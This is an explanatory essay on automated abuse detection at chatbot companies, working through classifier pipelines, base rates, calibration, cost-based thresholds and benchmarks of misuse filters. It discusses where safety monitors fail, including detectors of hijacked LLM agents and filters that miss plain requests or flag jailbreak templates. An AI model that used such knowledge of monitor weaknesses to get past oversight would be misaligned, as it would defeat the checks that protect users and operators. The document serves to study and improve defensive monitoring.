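# How Much Trust to Place in Automated Abuse Detection

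## What automated abuse detection does and what it means to trust it

Automated abuse detection means using software to find people who break an online service's rules or use the service to break the law. Email providers, social networks and payment companies have long relied on it, and AI chatbot companies now use it too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, scan conversations for signs of fraud, malware, child sexual abuse, planned violence and work on weapons. Some abuse is visible in a single message, while some only becomes visible across several weeks of an account's activity.

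Most automated abuse detection systems are built around a classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of content or behaviour is to be abusive. When the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the software records the case, withholds an answer, or closes the account. A company has to decide which of these steps the software should take alone and which should wait for a person's decision.

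### One conversation through the pipeline

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him break into a company's payroll server and says the company has hired him to test its defences. Such testing is an ordinary job in computer security, but a thief would make the same claim.

A fast classifier that uses little compute checks his message, as it checks everybody's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity, the areas that OpenAI guards most closely. The payroll question does, so it goes to a stronger model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The safety reasoner matches the chatbot's reply to a category in a written list of threats and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk. The topic flag alone doesn't show what the man intends.

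The first stage of Anthropic's system looks for harm directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the chatbot already computes while composing a reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from a small Claude model, rereads the exchange. The final score combines the two, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic from December 2025, the system scored conversations without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 in every 100 exchanges it received. The probe's false alarms did little harm because they only used some extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues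 that a stage that escalates instead of refusing can tolerate many more false alarms.

One exchange is rarely enough to establish what the payroll man is up to, so the next stage is a review of his account. OpenAI may send accounts that reach a set level of risk to "deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review". In cybersecurity, repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack would count against him. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together, which can expose a pattern that no single conversation shows. A company can also use an AI investigator for this stage, an agent that gathers evidence from several sources and proposes a verdict.

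A person may then review the flagged conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, says that trained staff read the conversation together with its surrounding context and the user's behaviour over time. They decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer investigation or can be dropped. OpenAI says it uses people here because software can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. It is less clear how many flags reach a person. The post, from April, says staff assess whatever the system flags, while OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated six days later, says only that they "may" review flagged content. This probably depends on the type of abuse. On these accounts, the payroll man could lose some of his access before anyone had read his messages.

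If the company acts against him, he can appeal. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support staff. Anthropic has a form for banned users, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says its Safeguards team can look further into the case. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that from January to June 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one for every ten appeals. Some of those bans are not for abuse in the everyday sense, since Anthropic also bans accounts opened from countries it does not serve.

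*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds one stage before those the user meets and one after. In the first, people or models label the examples that classifiers learn from. In the last, auditors check the running system for bias and for weaknesses that attackers could use.

### Why companies automate

The most obvious reason to automate abuse detection is volume. Anthropic needs its classifiers to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. That total rose nearly eightfold in half a year, to an average of about 63,000 bans a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, Anthropic would need some 1,300 people working eight-hour days without a day off, even before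 counting the accounts it reviewed but did not ban.

The volume of posts is also why the pipeline has a cheap stage. Kath and colleagues note that running a large model over every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to save it for ambiguous posts that smaller models misread, such as sarcasm or complex harassment. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system used roughly a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large classifier on everything.

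Speed matters because a chatbot's reply appears within seconds, and no human reviewer could check it while the user waits. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses a reply partway through when the model's internal activity looks suspicious, runs a separate check, and then blocks the rest or lets it continue.

Privacy is also a reason to automate detection, but only in comparison with a service where people would otherwise do the reading. If software reads everything, staff need to read very little, and OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and has them work inside secure systems. But software also makes it possible to scan every private conversation.

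The last reason is to spare reviewers from spending their working days looking at disturbing material. For known images of child sexual abuse, companies use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with those in a database, so software can recognise an image without anyone having to look at it again. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and 12,614 of them came from hash matches. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for images not yet in any database, which works from what an image shows and can wrongly flag an innocent one.

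### The ladder of actions

What a company does with a flag ranges from nothing the user would notice to a call to the police. In rough order of severity:

1. Log the case. The system keeps a record and the user carries on as before. OpenAI lists additional monitoring of an account among its possible responses.
2. Answer more cautiously. The user still gets a reply. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives ahead of the user's message, when a classifier suspects spam or malware. It can also hand the request to a less capable model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter setting that refuses more requests, and applies it to accounts it considers higher-risk.
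3. Block the reply. For individual users of ChatGPT, a blocked reply or a warning is the usual response, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.
4. Restrict the account. It stays open but loses something, such as the ability to share chats or to use the most advanced biology or cybersecurity features.
5. Ban the user. The company closes the account and may also close others that belong to the same person. OpenAI describes this as a response to "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances.
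6. Refer the user to the police or a child-protection body. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* allows for it in egregious cases of biological misuse.

Mistakes on higher rungs are harder to undo. Someone whose reply is blocked can rephrase the question, but someone who loses an account has to appeal and wait, and a company cannot undo a police visit. The number of people affected also matters. If OpenAI banned a business that had built a product on an OpenAI model, all of that product's users would lose access to it. OpenAI therefore lets such customers label traffic by end user, so that it can act against one person.

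### Four ways to count errors

Imagine that a classifier has scored 1,000 conversations and that careful reviewers have established the truth about each one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are abusive, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of abusive cases that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are abusive, 80 of 125, or 64%.

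The last two are easy to confuse. In this table, more than a third of the flagged users did nothing wrong, although a false-positive rate of 5% can sound as if only 5% of them were innocent. The table also overstates the precision to expect in practice, because real abuse is usually much rarer than 10%. In the system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations in 100,000. At that prevalence, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a far lower precision.

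Published figures do not always make clear which of these quantities they report. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, while Anthropic's announcement of the same system calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference hardly matters for the false-positive rate, since a system that flags 0.05% of all queries cannot be flagging much more than 0.05% of the legitimate ones. But the flag rate does not determine precision, because fifty flags in 100,000 exchanges could be fifty would-be poisoners or fifty chemistry students.

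### Calibrated scores and calibrated reliance

A calibrated score is one that matches observed frequency: of the cases that a classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% are abusive. Anyone with scores and verified outcomes can check this. Calibrated reliance is about the people who run the system. It means relying on the system as far as its measured reliability for the task at hand warrants, and no further. (Engineers also use the word more loosely. Cunningham and colleagues "calibrated" several of their classifiers by moving the threshold until they flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes how often a classifier fires. Whether 0.8 means 80% remains open.)

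How well a classifier is calibrated is a separate matter from whether a company relies on it appropriately. If a fraud classifier is perfectly calibrated, 200 of every 1,000 accounts that score exactly 0.8 belong to innocent people. A company that bans every account scoring 0.8 or more without further checks will ban those 200 people, because it treats an accurate probability as proof. Another classifier might be poorly calibrated, giving a score of 0.9 to cases of which only 30% are abusive. But if the company has learned the true rate by sampling those cases, and uses the flag only to queue them for a second check, it is relying on the classifier about as much as it should.

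Poorly calibrated scores are a known problem when language models do the labelling. Kath and colleagues report a 2025 study by Zhang in which models such as Flan-T5 labelled too few messages as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, which had been safety-trained using human feedback, labelled too many. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the models erred in the same directions across several datasets and prompt wordings. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore change who gets flagged without changing its policy.

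### Trusted to do what, about what, and for whom

How much to trust a classifier depends on the action it triggers, because a classifier that is good enough to justify one action may be nowhere near good enough for another. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false positives. The company accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A user with an innocent question about lab results got an answer from Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. This was a nuisance, but banning users based on the same flags would have been indefensible. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained version that cut diversions to Opus 5 by about 85%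 in the company's own tests.

The type of abuse matters too, even within one product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out different rules for different categories. Riskier cybersecurity requests may go to an older model, while attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer. If a classifier stops a request before the model has produced any output, the customer still pays for it in biology, frontier language model development and hidden reasoning extraction, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity. In effect, Anthropic trusts its biology classifier enough to charge for a refusal, but not its cybersecurity classifier.

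The same classifier can also work well for the general public and badly for a particular group, such as security testers, whose legitimate work looks like an attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. The standard safeguards therefore stop nearly all of this legitimate work for security testers. Both companies therefore run verification programmes and treat accounts according to how far they trust them, and OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool". If the payroll man really is a security tester, a flag on his question may justify sending it to a weaker model or suggesting that he apply for verification, but it does not justify closing his account.

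## Rare abuse, false alarms and where to set the threshold

If one conversation in 10,000 were abusive, which is plausible for serious abuse, the classifier in the table of 1,000 conversations would be wrong about more than 99% of the people it flagged. A company can calculate this error rate before launch and should take it into account when deciding what to let the software do.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

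Let π stand for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of all conversations, a share π × R is abusive and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × F is legitimate but flagged all the same. Precision is the abusive part of the flagged total:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. With the figures from the table, it gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

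The rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of abusive to legitimate cases. A flag multiplies the odds by R/F, which is 80%/5% = 16 for the classifier in the table. At a prevalence of 10%, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, it raises them from 1 to 9,999 to 16 to 9,999, which is a precision of about 0.16%. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the starting odds are more than a thousand times lower in the second.

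### Ten million conversations

Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million conversations in a day and 1,000 of them are abusive. Its classifier is better than the one in the table, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 of the abusive conversations and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 legitimate ones. About 0.9% of the roughly 100,900 flags are correct.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, one day's flags take about 8,400 hours to review. The company would need more than 1,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and they would spend almost nine hours for each abusive conversation they found. Banning every flagged user without review would avoid that work but result in 105 wrongful bans for each correct one.

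Better recall would hardly help, while a lower false-positive rate would help a great deal:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 100,940 | 0.9% | 8,412 |
| 100% | 1% | 100,990 | 1.0% | 8,416 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 10,949 | 8.7% | 912 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 1,950 | 48.7% | 162 |

As a rule of thumb, about half the flags are correct when the false-positive rate equals prevalence times recall. Here, that rate is roughly one false alarm per 10,500 legitimate conversations.

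Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The base-rate fallacy is judging evidence of something without considering how common that thing is. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% of break-ins would still have 58% of its alarms be real. Axelsson doubted that the detectors of the time could keep false alarms so rare and still catch most attacks.

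The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, also draws on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its warnings are false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security, and his traffic figures were assumptions. But the formula works for any figures, and a reviewer in the 10-million example would see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one.

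Recent AI monitors have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for AI agents that have started following an attacker's hidden instructions. One detector ranks a random hijacked session above a random normal one about 88% of the time. Yet if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, and if 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% would be.

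*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark. It instead reports the recall that each monitor reaches while its false-positive rate stays below 10%. This is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but a service with 10 million conversations a day could not run one at that setting, because it would produce about a million false flags daily.

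A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on the questions it receives. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the company's system, reports false-positive rates of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26% on those from GPQA, a much harder one. If a tenth of a service's chemistry questions were of the harder kind, the overall rate would be about 4%. A company that applied the lower figure to a service used mainly by chemists would underestimate its false alarms many times over.

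### Adding a second stage

Arithmetic like this is a good reason to check flags with a second classifier before anyone acts on them. A first stage with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5% would pass on 980 abusive conversations and about 500,000 legitimate ones, so only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. If the second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 882 true flags and about 5,000 false ones remain, a precision of 15%.

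Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The first stage multiplies the odds by 98/5, or 19.6, and the second by 90/1, or 90. Together they multiply the odds by 1,764, raising them from 1:9,999 to 1,764:9,999. Reviewing the remaining flags would take about 490 hours, which is a day's work for 61 people, or about 33 minutes for each abusive conversation found. However, the system misses 118 abusive conversations instead of 50.

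Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the stages make their mistakes independently. The second stage must be equally likely to misjudge a legitimate conversation whether or not the first stage flagged it, and the same must hold for abusive conversations. This is often untrue, because the legitimate conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that look like abuse, such as those from toxicology students and security testers. Whatever misled the first classifier may well mislead the second. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

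The next table shows what happens if the second stage keeps more of the false flags than expected.

| System | True flags | False flags | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 8,400 |
| Two stages, second keeps 1% of false flags | 882 | 5,000 | 15% | 490 |
| Two stages, second keeps 3% | 882 | 15,000 | 5.6% | 1,320 |
| Two stages, second keeps 10% | 882 | 50,000 | 1.7% | 4,240 |

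Dependence can also help the company. The first stage probably catches the more blatant abusive conversations, so the second stage may keep more than 90% of them. But this can add at most 98 true flags, while the number of false flags can grow tenfold.

Using a different model for the second stage may not make its errors independent of the first stage's. Abbasi and colleagues gave the same monitoring instructions to two models from different companies, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from both models being right, but a rough calculation from their published flag rates suggests that independent mistakes would have produced a kappa of only about 0.35 to 0.5. The two models therefore seem to have shared many errors.

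Sometimes the dependence between stages is deliberate, as in the combined score that Cunningham and colleagues use. This is fine as long as nobody estimates the error rate of the whole chain by multiplying two separately measured error rates. The safe approach is to measure the second stage on the cases that reach it, or to measure the whole chain at once, as Anthropic did for the flag rate in its shadow deployment.

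Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence of abuse when they are independent. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an abuser who used it only for abuse, a single flag from the one-stage classifier would mean a 0.9% chance of abuse, two independent flags 47%, and three 99%. But a toxicology student who triggers the classifier on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday for the same innocent reason, so her tenth flag adds almost no evidence to the first. Waiting for more evidence can still be sensible. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting times.

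### A threshold from costs

How sure should a company be before it acts? Let p be the probability that a case is abusive, C_false the cost of acting against a legitimate user, and C_miss the cost of leaving an abusive one alone. If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

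If a wrongful ban and a missed abuser are equally harmful, the threshold for a ban is a 0.5 probability of abuse. If a wrongful ban does 10 units of harm and a missed abuser does 40, the threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2. The company should then ban anyone with more than a 20% chance of being an abuser, including some people who are probably innocent. Elkan (2001) makes the same point about banks in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

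The threshold can differ from case to case, even with a single classifier. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 in customer annoyance by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

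The rule gives a lower threshold for blocking a reply than for banning a user, because wrongly blocking a reply does less harm. If a wrongful ban counts as 10 units of harm, a wrongly blocked reply as 1, and a miss as 40 in either case, the threshold is 0.2 for a ban and about 0.024 for a block.

### Leaving uncertain cases to a reviewer

So far the company has had only two options, but it can also defer, which means passing the case to a person or a stronger system. Suppose a review costs 1 and always reaches the right answer. (Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes review worth less than it is here.) The three options then have these expected costs:

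- banning costs 10 × (1 − p)
- leaving the case alone costs 40 × p
- reviewing it costs 1

Banning costs less on average than reviewing when p is above 0.9, and doing nothing costs less than reviewing when p is below 0.025. So the company should ban automatically above 0.9, review between 0.025 and 0.9, and do nothing below 0.025. The old threshold of 0.2 now falls inside the review band. At that point, banning and doing nothing would each cost 8 on average, while a review costs 1.

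In general, the lower edge of the band is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, and the upper edge is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrongful ban. Lowering the cost of a review widens the band at both ends. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's Gemini models, describes a version in which the reviewer is another model. A probe handles a message alone if the message's score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one. A language model that uses more computing handles the cases in between, so moving the thresholds changes how much computing the system uses.

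These costs also show whether the flags in the 10-million example are worth reviewing. If the company knows only that the one-stage classifier flagged a conversation, p is 0.9%, which is below the band. Reviewing all 100,940 flags would cost 100,940 units, while ignoring them would cost 950 × 40, or 38,000. So although the classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, the company would do better to ignore its flags than to review them all. With the two-stage system and independent errors, p is 15%, well inside the band. Reviewing those flags would cost about 5,900 units, against about 35,000 for ignoring them and 50,000 for banning everyone. If the second stage let through 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, p would drop to 1.7% and the flags would no longer be worth reviewing.

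Individual scores are more informative than these averages, since some flagged conversations are much more suspicious than others. A company can review the highest-scoring flags even when reviewing all of them would be a waste, but only if it knows what the scores mean.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The cost rule compares p with a threshold such as 0.9, so p has to be a real probability. If only half of the accounts that score 0.9 are abusive, banning them automatically costs an average of 5 per decision, compared with 1 for a review.

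A classifier can be good at separating abuse from legitimate use and still give misleading probabilities. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The best model for user messages was off by 14.4 percentage points on average, and the best for chatbot replies by 11.4. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%, so a system that sent only low-confidence cases to a reviewer would send few.

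Newer guard models can do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of about 9 points for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, but on a different set of tests. It also counts how often a model is wrong while more than 90% confident. This count is useful because, with the costs above, a wrong "unsafe" verdict at that confidence leads to a ban that nobody checks. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest models at telling safe from unsafe, made substantially more of these high-confidence errors than LLaDA-Guard.

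When abuse is rare, a useless classifier can also have a low average calibration error. A program that gave every conversation a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated in the 10-million example and would never catch anyone. The scores need to be accurate near 0.025 and 0.9, where the company's decision changes.

Poor calibration also makes it hard to plan how many reviewers to hire. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard model that decides a case itself when its confidence is high enough and defers the rest. The paper set the threshold so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases, but without the paper's calibration method, the model decided only 34% to 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks. A company that had hired enough reviewers for a fifth of its cases would have had about three times that many to review.

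Temperature scaling can correct a model's scores by making them all more or less extreme by a single factor, which the developer picks using labelled examples. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it worked well for replies, while contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples, did better on user messages. For classifiers that rank cases well but give scores that are too extreme, Elkan suggests finding by experiment which raw score corresponds to the probability the company wants.

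### When prevalence changes

Even a perfectly calibrated score stops being accurate when abuse becomes more or less common. Many classifiers are trained on data that is half abusive and half legitimate, because a realistic sample would contain too little abuse to learn from. Scores calibrated on such data are far too high on real traffic.

Correcting them takes one more use of the odds. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a formula that for two classes comes down to this:

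new odds = old odds × (odds of abuse in real traffic / odds of abuse in the training data)

If a classifier trained on balanced data gives a conversation a score of 0.9, the old odds are 9 to 1 and the training odds are 1 to 1. If one real conversation in 10,000 is abusive, the new odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. A case that seemed to call for an automatic ban now falls far below the review band. On the classifier's original scale, the band would run from about 0.996 to 0.99999, so software that rounds scores to two decimal places could not apply the rule.

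Prevalence can also change after launch. Suppose a company has calibrated its scores correctly for one abusive account in 10,000, and then a fraud ring moves to another service and prevalence falls tenfold. An account that scores 0.9 now has a 47% chance of being abusive, so more than half of the people banned at that score are innocent, even though the classifier and threshold haven't changed. If prevalence instead rises tenfold, an account that scores 0.5 has a 91% chance of being abusive, and the company is reviewing accounts that it could safely ban.

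The correction needs an estimate of the new prevalence, which a company can get by having people check a sample of live traffic. Saerens and colleagues also offer a method that needs no new labels. It starts from the training prevalence, corrects all the scores, uses their average as the new estimate of prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tried it on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. That gain is useful, but in the 10-million example an error of even one percentage point would be a hundred times the true prevalence. The method is probably no substitute for checking a sample when abuse is rare.

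The formula also assumes that only the amount of abuse has changed, while abusive and legitimate cases each look the same as before. This assumption fails when attackers change their methods or a new group of users arrives. Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector on agents working in fields missing from its training data, such as medicine or banking, without changing its threshold. Its false-positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the field, to 50–72%. Correcting for prevalence cannot fix this, because legitimate sessions now get higher scores. The company has to collect new labelled cases and recalibrate.

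### Can anyone put these costs on one scale?

Many people will object to the numbers 10, 40 and 1. If the unit is a five-minute review, a wrongful ban counts the same as 50 minutes of a reviewer's time, which is hard to defend to someone who has lost years of work along with an account. The losses also fall on different people: the banned user, the victim of a missed fraud, and the company that pays for the reviews. Losing an account and being defrauded are different kinds of harm, and some people would add that punishing an innocent person is a wrong that no saving elsewhere can offset.

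Elkan notes that costs need not be in money and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, but this doesn't explain how to compare them. A company makes the comparison even if it never writes it down. When it has only two options, to act or not, choosing a threshold also sets how many false alarms it treats as being as bad as one miss. If it acts whenever p is above t, that number is (1 − t)/t, which is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 99 at 0.01.

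Technical ways of choosing a threshold can hide this ratio. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds with the Youden index, which finds the highest sum of recall and the share of legitimate cases that the classifier doesn't flag. This gives both error rates equal weight. If one case in 10,000 is abusive, a percentage point of the false-positive rate affects 9,999 times as many cases as a percentage point of recall, so the method treats one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The paper's other threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, which catches all of those examples however many false alarms it causes.

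*FlexGuard* (2026) lets an operator choose between strict, moderate and loose settings, which flag content at risk scores of 20, 40 and 60 out of 100. If those scores were calibrated probabilities, choosing strict would mean treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, and choosing loose would mean treating it as only two-thirds as bad. FlexGuard's scores follow a written rubric instead, so the operator is still choosing a ratio, but its true value is unknown.

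I think the reply succeeds against the view that a threshold can be free of value judgements. It does not show that any particular ratio is fair, and it is compatible with the view that some wrongs are too serious to weigh against other harms. A company that refuses to ban anyone without a human check treats a wrongful automatic ban as infinitely bad, which puts the upper edge of the review band at 1.

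People who disagree about how bad a wrongful ban is disagree only about the band's upper edge, which moves from 0.9 to 0.99 if the weight given to that harm rises from 10 to 100. The lower edge stays at 0.025 because it depends only on the weights given to a review and to missed abuse.

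## What tests of abuse classifiers measure and what they leave out

The calculations so far treated recall, false-positive rates and calibrated scores as known. Before launch, a company has to estimate them by running its classifier on a test set, a collection of cases already labelled as abusive or legitimate. The results depend on the classifier, which cases are in the test set, and who labelled them.

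### Building a test set

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) describes BELLS, a benchmark for software that checks chatbot prompts for misuse. The team collected 990 prompts, mostly from existing datasets, in three equal groups: harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful group has 30 prompts for each of 11 types of harm, from fraud to weapons. GPT-4 labelled the prompts, and two AI safety experts then checked the labels. A prompt stayed in the borderline or harmful group only if both experts agreed, after discussion if necessary. The team also made more than 5,000 disguised versions of the prompts, for example by scrambling the text or putting the request inside a story.

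Each of these choices affects the results. A third of the undisguised prompts are harmful, which is thousands of times the share in the example of 10 million conversations. With 30 prompts per type of harm, one prompt changes a detection rate by more than three percentage points. Requiring the experts to agree probably made the hardest cases much easier to judge before they reached a classifier.

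The number of legitimate cases in a test also limits what it can show. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n legitimate cases, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For the 330 harmless prompts in BELLS, that upper limit is 0.9%, or about 90,000 false flags a day on the service with 10 million conversations. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 legitimate cases without one false alarm.

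### AUC, F1 and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

AUC, which some papers call AUROC, is the chance that a classifier scores a random abusive case higher than a random legitimate one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an AUC of 0.5. The name stands for "area under the curve", where the curve shows how recall rises with the false-positive rate as the operator lowers the threshold.

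AUC is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it covers every possible threshold, including those that no company could use in practice. The part of the curve with a false-positive rate below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the area. A very large service may have to operate in that part, where a classifier with an AUC of 0.951 could catch almost all abuse and one with an AUC of 0.950 could catch almost none.

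F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since precision depends on prevalence, F1 does too. The classifier from the table of 1,000 conversations, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, would get these results:

| Share of cases that are abusive | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.865 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.711 |
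| 1% | 14% | 0.237 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.003 |

A balanced test, in which half the cases are abusive, can favour the classifier that would do worse where abuse is rare. Suppose classifier A has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, while B has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the balanced test, A has the higher F1, at 0.95 compared with 0.82. When one case in 10,000 is abusive, B's F1 is about 30 times higher than A's, because 6.5% of B's flags are correct, compared with 0.2% of A's. A program that flagged everything would still get an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced test.

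The prevalence of abuse doesn't affect recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the measure that Pramod and colleagues use. However, the figure is only useful to a company whose legitimate users resemble those in the test.

### Dedicated filters against general models

Mariaccia and colleagues used BELLS to compare five dedicated products with six general language models. They told each general model to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. All six models finished ahead of all five products. Some of the results were:

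| System | Harmful prompts caught, asked directly | Harmful prompts caught, disguised | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
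| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's main table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped, because the figures match its breakdown by type of harm only the other way round. They are corrected here.)

LLM Guard caught most disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones. It appears to detect the disguise rather than the harm. A blog post on the benchmark, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that most of the dedicated systems flagged anything inside a known jailbreak template (a prompt format written to get past a model's safeguards), even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. NeMo, the best of the five products, is itself GPT-3.5, a general model, with a more elaborate prompt.

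The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, whose makers designed them to spot jailbreaks or planted instructions, not harmful content in general. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real misuse filter has to deal with both. This is a good reason not to rely on either product alone, but it does not show that they fail at their intended job.

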